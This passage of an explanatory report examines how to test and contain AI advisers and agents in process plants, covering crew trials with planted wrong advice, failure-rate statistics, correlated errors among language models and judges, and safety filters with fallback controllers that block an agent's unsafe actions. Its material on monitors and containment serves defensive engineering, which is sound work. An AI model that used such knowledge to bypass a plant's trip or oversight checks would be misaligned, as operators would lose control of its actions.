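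The other two studies, both from 2002, compared degrees of automation in following procedures. In the first, on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, but automation had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. It is unclear who took part, because one slide describes the participants as mostly engineers working alone and a later table lists them as licensed operators.

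The second, at Halden, became the centre of the dispute after *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported it in full. Licensed crews ran test procedures on a simulated plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In some runs, a valve failed to close. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the valve. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction.

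That improvement was large, but the statistical evidence for it was borderline (p = 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 1 time in 20). There was stronger evidence that, as automation increased, operators reported more of the difficulties that come from being out of touch with the process, which supports the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed those reports too easily. They made four other objections:

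- The automated procedure system never failed. Only the valve did.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, rather than what they currently showed.
- With eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

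For an AI adviser, the most important objection is that the Halden crews had a broken valve but a working assistant, which is when an assistant ought to help. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or misleads people. The Halden results are a good reason not to assume that more automation always makes crews less aware, but they can't show how a trained crew would respond to a confident wrong diagnosis.

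### Research with language models

Some research on language models in nuclear plants begins with trust rather than plant safety. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, reviews 41 papers on what makes people trust automated systems. More than half were about the system's trustworthiness, and only five were about the user's skill. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

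They were also running experiments on whether colour-coding a model's stated confidence changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They planned to compare university students with laboratory employees, neither of whom can substitute for licensed operators. Such experiments can show whether people notice or understand the colours, but a plant would still need to test its own crews to find out whether the colours prevent an overfill.

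The same laboratory has tested MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises NRC documents, partly by studying how far users trust it. Boring and colleagues' framework for evaluating language models includes tests with users on actual tasks when a system is ready to be deployed. They distinguish "human-in-the-loop" evaluation, in which people help to judge the model, from evaluation of the system's usability. A buyer should ask which kind a supplier means, because experts can grade all of a model's answers without anyone observing how operators act on them.

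*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, that would support operators as they follow procedures. One program diagnoses the fault from 33 plant measurements, and another finds the right procedure steps and screens. A computer model of human memory and attention then predicts how long operators will take and where they are likely to get confused. If the estimated risk of human error is too high, the system requires a person's approval before going further.

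The researchers report that the system can anticipate problems caused by the screens and hold back unsafe recommendations. A simulated operator is an easy way to find a confusing menu before a real crew sees it. But it can make only the kinds of mistakes its designers built in, so it is a poor guide to how far people will believe a well-written answer. Xiao and colleagues also claim that automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors people make when they diagnose faults by hand, but it would replace those errors with the program's own and take away the practice operators need to notice the program's errors.

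### Designing the trial

A plant can borrow much of the design of its trial from earlier human-factors research. An NRC study of control-room staffing compared a normal crew with a smaller one, using eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant and five accident scenarios, including an overfilled steam generator. A trial of an adviser could use the same arrangement, with each crew working some scenarios with the adviser and some without. Half the crews should start with the adviser and half without, so that practice during the trial doesn't favour either condition. The two sets of scenarios need to be equally difficult but not identical, or crews will remember the answers.

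The participants should be the plant's own operators, in their usual crews. If too few are available, former operators are a better substitute than students. The NRC planned to use formerly licensed operators at its test facility to check whether results from its earlier experiments applied more widely.

For the column, the trial might contain these scenarios:

| Fault | What the adviser does | What the testers learn |
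|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Nothing, because it is switched off | How often crews fail unaided |
| Familiar | Gives right advice | Whether good advice helps, and how long it takes to use |
| Familiar | Gives wrong advice that other instruments contradict | How often crews follow it |
| Two at once | Identifies one and omits the other | Whether crews look for the second |
| Unfamiliar | Gives whatever answer it produces | How the pair performs where advice is least reliable |
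| Unfamiliar | Nothing, because it is switched off | Whether crews would have done better alone |
| Familiar | Stops responding halfway through | Whether crews can finish the diagnosis in time |

The planted wrong advice should come from mistakes the adviser made in its accuracy test. Invented mistakes are likely to be too obvious, so crews would reject them more often than real ones.

Each crew should also see a long run of right answers before the first wrong one. If every third answer is wrong, crews will soon start to check everything, which they wouldn't do after months of good advice. Testers should report the response to the first error separately. They also have to correct for how often they planted errors. Suppose that crews fail in 2 per cent of runs after right advice and 64 per cent after wrong advice. A trial with wrong advice in a quarter of its runs would have an overall failure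 rate of 17.5 per cent, but for an adviser that is wrong 1 time in 20, the same two rates would give about 5 per cent. Testers should therefore report the failure rates after right and wrong advice separately.

The scenarios should run at the plant's real speed, with other alarms and telephone calls. Yamani and colleagues found some studies in which people relied on automation more when the risk was high, and others in which they relied on it less. Plant managers therefore can't assume that a crew will behave on a busy night shift as it did in a calm demonstration.

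When the adviser stops, the screen may go blank or keep showing its last answer. The trial should include both cases. A blank screen is obvious, but an old answer may look current long after the level has changed.

Testers should use the simulator's log to judge whether a run succeeded. For the column, the log records when the operator cut the feed, how high the level rose and whether the trip operated. A run still counts as a failure if the trip prevented an accident, because the trial measures the operator's response. Testers should also note which instruments the crew consulted before acting, since a crew that accepted correct advice without checking it would probably have accepted wrong advice too.

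The crew's opinions of the adviser should count least, because a crew that followed wrong advice without realising it may rate the adviser as excellent. Their opinions can still reveal problems that the log doesn't show, such as the difficulties that operators reported at Halden.

### What the pair does to the column

Suppose a trial gives the failure rates above, 2 per cent after right advice and 64 per cent after wrong advice. Unaided operators fail 10 per cent of the time. All these figures are invented. If the adviser is wrong in 5 per cent of overfills, the failure rate of the pair is:

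0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent

That is half the unaided rate. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining failures follow wrong advice, although only 1 answer in 20 is wrong. In unfamiliar faults, where 45 per cent of the advice is wrong, the result is very different:

0.55 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.64 = 0.299, or about 30 per cent

Treating the operator as an independent check would have hidden most of this. Assuming that operators catch wrong advice 9 times in 10, the same calculation would give 5.6 per cent for unfamiliar faults instead of 30 per cent.

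The calculation also shows how a less accurate adviser can be safer. Suppose a second adviser is wrong twice as often, in 10 per cent of overfills, but shows its evidence so clearly that operators fail only 20 per cent of the time after wrong advice. The pair's failure rate is then 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.038, compared with 0.051 with the more accurate adviser.

With the original adviser, operators do better than they would alone only while less than about 13 per cent of its advice is wrong. Its average error rate can be below that even if its error rate for some faults is well above it. If 1 overfill in 20 is unfamiliar, an adviser that is wrong in 45 per cent of those and 2.9 per cent of the rest is wrong in 5 per cent overall. The plant's overall failure rate would halve, but its crews would fail three times as often in the unfamiliar overfills as they usually do unaided. If the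 share of unfamiliar overfills rose to 1 in 4, perhaps after the plant changed its feed or equipment, the overall failure rate would return to about 10 per cent and the adviser would no longer improve it.

Unaided crews probably also fail more than 10 per cent of the time on unfamiliar faults. If they fail 40 per cent of the time, an adviser that reduces this to 30 per cent is an improvement, even though it gives so much wrong advice. The trial therefore needs to test unaided crews on unfamiliar faults as well as familiar ones. But operators are least able to recognise bad advice when a fault is unfamiliar, so the 64 per cent figure may be too low for those faults. Testers should measure it separately for each kind of fault.

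### Reducing the harm from wrong advice

The most common proposal is for the adviser to explain its advice. According to lecture slides on a NASA site, transparency supports situation awareness and so can reduce the problems that grow with more automation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display made a difference, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

Whether an explanation helps probably depends largely on what it contains. Bye distinguishes explaining how a system works inside, which he doesn't expect of AI, from explaining the reasons for its conclusion. An explanation such as "the level reading is steady, but 100 kg a minute more is entering than leaving" gives the operator two things to check. A paragraph of plausible reasoning takes longer to read and may only make a wrong answer more convincing. Yamani and colleagues warn that too much retrieved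 text can bury the important message. The trial should compare failure rates with and without the explanation, separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that makes all advice more persuasive will help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong.

Displayed confidence helps only if it is low when the adviser is wrong. Suppose that it works unusually well, and flags half the wrong answers without ever flagging a right one. Operators ignore the flagged answers and fail at their unaided rate of 10 per cent. In unfamiliar faults, the pair's failure rate is then:

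0.55 × 0.02 + 0.225 × 0.10 + 0.225 × 0.64 = 0.178, or about 18 per cent

That is much better than 30 per cent, but worse than the 10 per cent assumed for operators on their own. During such faults, an adviser that refuses to answer may be safer than one that answers with a warning.

A plant could also ask operators to record their own diagnosis before they see the adviser's. This makes the two judgements more independent, keeps operators in practice, and gives them a reason to check another instrument when the two disagree. It also takes time, though. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

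Suppose that requiring operators to give their own diagnosis raises the failure rate after right advice from 2 to 4 per cent and lowers it after wrong advice from 64 to 40 per cent. If 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, the overall failure rate rises from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent. In unfamiliar faults, which are the most dangerous cases, it falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Managers who looked only at the average would reject the requirement, although it prevents a third of the failures in unfamiliar faults. The diagnosis should be short, perhaps a choice from a list of causes that includes "don't know", and the plant should drop the requirement when operators have only a minute or two to act.

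None of this works for long if operators forget how to diagnose a fault. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them time on a simulator. Plants could similarly switch the adviser off for some shifts in steady running and for some simulator sessions. Training also has to prepare crews for faults nobody has thought of. They can't rehearse these, but they can practise general methods, such as comparing flows when they doubt a level reading. Bainbridge expected the most reliable automation to need the most training, because operators get so little practice at work.

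An NRC report reviews adaptive automation, in which the system does more or less depending on conditions such as the operator's workload or performance. Such an adviser could hold back its diagnosis of minor faults on a quiet shift and offer it immediately on a busy one. Operators would still get some practice at diagnosing faults, but they would have to know which mode the adviser was in. Otherwise they might take its silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

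Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice at random so that they have to stay alert. Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. On the working column, each extra percentage point of wrong advice also adds about 0.6 points to the failure rate. Raising the share of wrong advice from 5 to 15 per cent would therefore make the operator and adviser together perform worse than the operator alone, unless operators became much more alert. Errors should be planted only in the simulator, where an overfill does no damage.

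The plant should repeat the unaided part of the trial every year or so and compare the results with those from before it installed the adviser. Suppose that after five years operators fail 20 per cent of the time without the adviser, up from 10 per cent, and 15 per cent of the time with it, because they have also become worse at spotting bad advice. Comparing only that year's results would show the adviser preventing a quarter of failures, although the column would be less safe than before the adviser was installed.

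## Working out what the tests can prove

An adviser that gives dangerous advice once in 50 overfills has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 test cases without a mistake (0.98¹⁰⁰). A clean result can therefore show only that the rate of dangerous advice is unlikely to be above some limit, which depends mainly on how many cases the testers ran.

### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

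Let *p* be the true probability that a system fails when the plant needs it. It succeeds once with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* times in a row, if the tests are independent, with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a system which only just fails to meet the claim would rarely pass. By convention, "rarely" means 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

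The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | The column's operator |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | The operator with a good adviser |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | The column's trip |
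| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | The best result in the SIL 2 band |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | The best result in the SIL 3 band |

Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. The chance that the system meets the claim also depends on how likely it was to be good before anyone tested it, so that chance may not be 95 per cent.

If the testers allow one failure, a bad system can pass with either no failures or one, so they have to solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 instead. For a claim of 1 in 100, this raises the number of tests from 299 to 473. They should decide beforehand whether to allow a failure. If they plan 299 tests, see one failure and only then extend the run to 473, a system that fails 1 time in 100 has two chances to pass and will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. The figure of 473 applies only if nobody fixes the fault,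 because a repaired adviser is a different system.

### Real overfills and simulated ones

The column overfills once in ten years on average. Collecting 299 real cases would take about 3,000 years, and the 29 cases needed for a claim of 1 in 10 would take 290 years. A company with 100 such columns could collect 299 cases in about 30 years, if the columns and their crews were similar enough to count together.

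A simulator removes the wait for real emergencies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing software would need to meet one very demanding target. Software that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years, but software that receives one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They set the 16-day case aside because they were concerned with fast flight-control software, but it suits an adviser that crews consult only in rare emergencies. At a minute per case, the column's adviser could answer 30,000 simulated cases in three weeks.

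Scoring the answers would take much longer. If an expert spent five minutes on each, 30,000 answers would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Tests with crews are slower still. Eight crews could share 59 runs at seven or eight each, but 299 runs would mean about 37 each and 3,000 would mean 375. Long before that, no crew would be surprised by an overfill. A plant might therefore test the adviser alone to 1 in 1,000, but it can realistically test the operator and adviser together only to about 1 in 10 or 1 in 20.

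### What the formula assumes

The test cases have to resemble the demands the system will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Suppose the column's adviser is wrong only when a blocked drain valve coincides with a frozen level reading, and that this accounts for 2 per cent of real overfills. If the simulator can't produce that combination, the adviser will pass every test, whether there are 299 or 30,000, even though its real failure rate is twice the 1 in 100 claimed.

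The tests also have to be independent. Putting 60 cases to the adviser in five wordings each produces 300 answers, but only 60 independent results if a case that fails in one wording fails in all of them. Sixty independent results are enough for a claim of 1 in 20, while a claim of 1 in 100 needs 300.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure makes another more likely on the next test. Applied to an adviser that fails exactly 1 time in 100, their formula gives these results:

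| Chance that a failure is followed by another | Chance of passing 299 tests | Tests needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 73% | 2,956 |

To avoid this, testers should draw each case separately and at random from the realistic mix of faults and wordings, instead of making many variations on a few cases. The adviser's failures may still cluster in one kind of fault, but that fault will appear in the tests about as often as it occurs in the plant. Testers should also start a new session for each case so that one answer can't influence the next.

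The formula treats *p* as fixed, which is hard to guarantee for a language model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program could become. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A developer who retrains a language model changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody can predict which answers will change. Smaller changes matter too. The fine-tuned model passed the reactor-operator exam three fewer times when the handbooks were divided differently.

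If the supplier updates the column's adviser every three months, each version has only a 1 in 40 chance of being in use during a real overfill, so the plant never builds up live experience of how any one version handles them. The plant should therefore fix the versions of the model, its instructions, the search software and the documents. If any of these changes, the plant should treat the adviser as a new system until it has passed the tests again. Rerunning the old cases takes little work because the correct answers already exist, but the supplier may have tuned the new version to those cases, so the plant needs fresh ones as well. If fixed software retrieves exactly the same evidence for every case before and after an update, the earlier test results for retrieval remain valid.

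A model that runs on a supplier's servers is harder to test because the supplier can change it without notice. *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven AI systems on difficult medical cases, found that the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. The cause could be an update or the randomness with which these models choose words. Testers can average out randomness by repeating the test, but if an unannounced update took place between runs, they would be combining results from two different systems.

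Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the scorers miss 1 dangerous answer in 5, an adviser that fails 1 time in 100 will appear to fail 1 time in 125, and the testers will need 373 clean results instead of 299. Using another language model as the scorer could make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

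### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, which were typically required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

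Engineers can also find faults, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement, but this can take far too long. When Butler and Finelli tried it with data from six programs, they found that even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures grew 3.7 times while the total testing time grew almost 12 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

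Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone who begins with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time *t* without failing has an even chance of running for at least another *t*. An agent that has adjusted the column for a year without causing an overfill therefore has about an even chance of going another year without one. The owner would accept one extra overfill in 100 years, but would need about 300 years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets that limit.

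In principle, a simulator could provide this. Three hundred years at one change every five minutes is about 32 million changes, and 100 computers, taking five seconds per change, could run them in less than three weeks. But the result would be reliable only if the simulator contained every condition that could lead the agent to overfill the column, in realistic proportions, and more runs cannot show that it does. Successive changes also depend on one another, so they would amount to fewer than 32 million independent tests.

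A careful simulator test can still support a modest claim, such as a failure rate of 1 in 100. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that plants should be designed so that they don't need extremely reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which nobody could claim a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good the evidence looked. Any further reliability had to come from separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

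### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge by starting with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updating it with the test results. But few people can justify a whole prior. An engineer may have reason to think that a system probably fails less than 1 time in 1,000, but no reason to think 1 in 2,000 is more likely than 1 in 5,000.

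Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the beliefs that the engineer can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the one that gives the least confidence in the system. For the column, suppose that an assessor believes with probability θ that the adviser gives dangerous advice no more than 1 time in 1,000, and has no view about the rest. The plant wants to claim 1 in 100. In the worst case, a good adviser fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 and a bad one fails just over 1 time in 100, because that makes the two hardest to tell apart. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

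θ × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

| Belief before testing that the rate is 1 in 1,000 or better | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

Strong earlier evidence can cut the tests to little more than a quarter of the standard 299, but a sceptical assessor needs almost twice the standard number. The result is only as good as the belief in the left-hand column, which has to rest on something other than the tests. For conventional software, it might come from a formal analysis of the code or from a development process designed to meet a particular SIL. Nobody can analyse a language model's billions of numbers in that way. A supplier's record helps less than one might expect. Someone who starts with no information and sees five successes in five attempts should put the chance of a sixth at 6 in 7, or 86 per cent, according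 to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give. Even that assumes the sixth product is like the others and that somebody has shown the first five to be as reliable as claimed.

A starting belief between 10 and 50 per cent therefore seems easier to defend for a language model, and the method then requires more tests. The fixed software around the model could justify a stronger starting belief, since engineers can inspect it line by line.

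Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that the tests are independent. They applied it to the protection system of a nuclear plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The column shows why, using an assessor who is 90 per cent confident in the adviser but sees a 5 per cent chance that it fails more than 1 time in 100, in clusters so tight that a test would almost certainly miss them. The assessor gives the remaining 5 per cent to bad advisers whose failures are independent. In the worst case, confidence in the claim then never rises above 93 per cent, however many tests the adviser passes. To become more confident, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt about clustered failures, for instance by improving how the testers choose the cases.

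"Conservative" has a narrower meaning in reliability assessment than in ordinary speech, because a prior is conservative only for a particular question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that a system will handle its next *m* demands correctly, and point out that the worst prior for this question differs from the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who reuses the pessimistic prior from one calculation in another may get an optimistic answer.

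### Using several models to check each other

If one model can't be shown to be reliable enough, a plant might use a second model to check it. Suppose each is dangerously wrong in 5 per cent of overfills. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of overfills, or 1 in 400.

Software engineers tried this long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that each of the column's two models fails in 1 per cent of easy faults and 41 per cent of hard ones, and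 that 1 fault in 10 is hard. Each still fails 5 per cent of the time overall, but both fail together in:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.017

That is about 1 overfill in 59, nearly seven times as often as the simple multiplication suggested.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked their wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so a plant that buys the two best models may get less independence than one that buys two average ones.

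Choosing models that behave differently somewhat reduces how often they make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how alike 38 models were from how much space a compression program could save by storing their answers together. The least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The company's name is a poor guide to how alike two models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence again whenever a supplier updates a model.

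Adding more models eventually stops helping, because no vote can find the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3 per cent predicted from how often each pair failed together. On science questions without a list of answers to choose from, the figure was 12.7 per cent. Some of these questions may have had a mistake in the answer key, which would also make every model look wrong. Voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

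The size of the effect is uncertain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) looked at the questions that at least one of six companies' models got wrong. Most of the models failed together on 47 per cent of these under one grading method and on 14 per cent under another. Failures were correlated under both methods, so a plant can rely on the finding that models tend to fail together, but not on another field's figure for how often.

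A second model can still catch many errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the best case for this. Four models from different companies solved each problem separately, and the answer most of them gave was right more often than the answer one model gave most often when asked repeatedly. On 198 difficult science questions, the four models' most common answer was wrong well over half the time, but all four agreed on a wrong answer only 6 times, so disagreement was a useful warning. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), one model approved three attempts to prove an unsolved mathematical problem, and a different company's model rejected all three.

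For a plant, it may matter more whether the second check uses different data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested pairs of checks on unsafe actions that an AI agent had proposed. An action went ahead only if both checks approved it. The right-hand column applies the results to a hypothetical adviser that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

| Second check | Unsafe proposals that both checks approved | Wrong advice remaining, from 5% |
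|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data | 74.2% | 3.7% |
| Different model, same data | 62.9% | 3.1% |
| Same model, independent data | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Different model, independent data | 22.9% | 1.1% |

These rates come from a benchmark and won't carry over to a plant, but the order makes sense, because two models that read the same stuck level sensor start from the same false level. When the shared data were out of date, giving one of two different models another data source cut approvals of unsafe actions from 81.7 to 7.3 per cent. When every source was degraded, the same change left approvals at 41.4 per cent. On the column, checking the level against the pressure at the bottom would use independent data and need no second model.

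Even a good pair of models needs as many tests as a single system to confirm the same failure rate. If each model fails 1 time in 100, multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The plant would have to run about 30,000 tests of the pair to confirm this. A shorter test could easily be misleading. If the models actually failed together 1 time in 1,000, they would still have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 299 tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli made this argument about voting programs, and it also applies to language models.

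### The objection that operators are not proven either

Nobody has tested the column's operator on 299 overfills, and the failure rate of 1 in 10 is only an assumption. It may therefore seem unfair to demand thousands of tests from an AI system that would help or replace a person. Littlewood and Strigini accepted a version of this argument. They argued that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk where people are known to fail often, as they thought was true in surgery.

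The objection is largely right for an adviser. If the plant claims only that the operator and adviser together fail no more than 1 time in 10, it needs 29 crew runs without a failure, not thousands. Analysts keep the claimed failure rate for operators at 1 in 10 because they lack proof of anything better, and they could apply the same limit to the pair.

Proving that the adviser is an improvement is harder, because the plant must compare two uncertain rates. It would need about 435 independent runs with the adviser and 435 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With eight crews, that is more than 100 runs each. Larger effects take fewer runs to detect: about 62 of each kind for a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, as in the earlier example of unfamiliar faults. A plant's trial can therefore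 reveal serious harm much more easily than it can prove that the adviser helps.

Another flaw in the objection is that people and software err differently. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so one undiscovered fault could mislead crews on the same day at every plant that uses it. Crews can share an error too, as those at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island did, but operators differ in experience, and one may notice what another missed.

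An agent should be compared with the controller and the people who adjust the column now, who between them let it overfill once in ten years. The operator's 1 in 10 isn't a useful comparison because it applies only once an emergency has begun, whereas any of the agent's changes could start one. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the agent causes overfills no more often than once in ten years would take 30 years of operation without an overfill.

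## Limiting what an AI that acts can do to the plant

A plant can surround an AI agent with equipment and software that are simple enough to test and that block most of the agent's bad decisions before they move a valve. Engineers then have less to prove about the agent itself, which helps because no plant will wait 30 years to find out how often an agent overfills a column.

The US Air Force already uses a system, Auto GCAS, that takes control from a pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) argues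 that the same approach can contain an AI controller that nobody can fully verify. Auto GCAS can't fly a mission, but it only has to recognise a coming collision and carry out one manoeuvre, and it does this in the same way whatever has gone wrong with the pilot.

### Four barriers around an agent

The column already has one barrier, its independent trip. The agent must not be able to bypass or reset the trip or change its setting. Even then, the trip could fail each time the agent causes an overfill, so the plant needs other barriers that act earlier.

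The simplest of these is a set of fixed limits on which settings the agent may change, how far and how fast. The ordinary control system should enforce them, because a fault in the agent's own software could also disable any limits inside it. Suppose the control system accepts feed rates from 90 to 110 per cent of normal and lets the agent change the feed by at most 2 percentage points at a time, once every five minutes. The agent then needs at least 20 minutes to go from 100 to 110 per cent, which gives the crew time to notice. A limit on speed alone would only delay the harm, since the same steps could take the feed to about 150 per cent in two hours.

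Software can guarantee that an AI's settings stay within limits, but not how the plant will respond to them. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system that ran the cooling plants of two commercial sites. The system had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on later readings, such as temperatures and flows. The software enforced the action limits by discarding any action that broke them. The researchers found the limits on later readings impossible to guarantee, because they depended on a prediction of how the plant would respond. The action limits sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action, so a plant also needs a rule for that case.

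The column's level depends on the agent's settings and can go too high even if each setting is within its limits. A safety filter is separate, simpler software that checks each proposed action against the current readings, then passes it on, changes it or blocks it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter must keep the system safe and, as far as that allows, stay close to the actions the main controller proposed.

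If the level in the column is already rising, rejecting the agent's next change won't stop it. The plant therefore also needs a fallback controller that takes over and brings the column to a safe condition, for example by cutting the feed to a low fixed rate and leaving the drain open. Because this controller does so little, engineers can run it through the 299 failure-free simulator cases needed to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100. They should also test it on the real column, where a valve that always moves in the simulator may stick.

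### Simplex and the safe way back

The Simplex architecture is a standard way of combining a filter with a fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a 20-year-old design for process-control systems. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars.

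Simplex has three parts. An advanced controller, which nobody has to verify, normally runs the plant. A baseline controller, which engineers have verified, is the fallback. A decision module, also verified, monitors the plant and switches between the two controllers. For the column, the agent would be the advanced controller.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the plant is still in what engineers call a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can keep it within its limits from then on. Waiting until the plant reaches a limit would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can't stop it in time. A car that can slow down by *a* metres per second every second, and is *d* metres from the wall, can stop in time only if its speed is no more than √(2*ad*).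 With *a* = 8 and *d* = 25, that is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h.

One common method uses a fixed boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and how long until the next check. The module switches as soon as the system leaves this smaller region.

A predictive safety filter instead makes a new calculation for each proposal. On the column, it would work like this:

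1. The agent proposes a feed rate.
2. The filter uses a model of the column to predict the level at the next check if it allows the change.
3. From that predicted state, it simulates the fallback taking over.
4. It allows the change if the simulated level stays within the limit throughout and ends in a condition that the fallback can hold indefinitely.
5. Otherwise it blocks the change and starts the fallback, if no safer change will do.

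Each permitted action must therefore leave the column in a state from which the fallback can recover it, a condition that Hobbs and colleagues call viability. If the column starts in a recoverable state and the filter permits only actions that lead to another recoverable state, the agent can never make it unrecoverable. The end of the simulation matters as much as the rest, because a ten-minute forecast that ends with the level at 89 per cent and rising doesn't show whether the column will still be safe in the eleventh minute.

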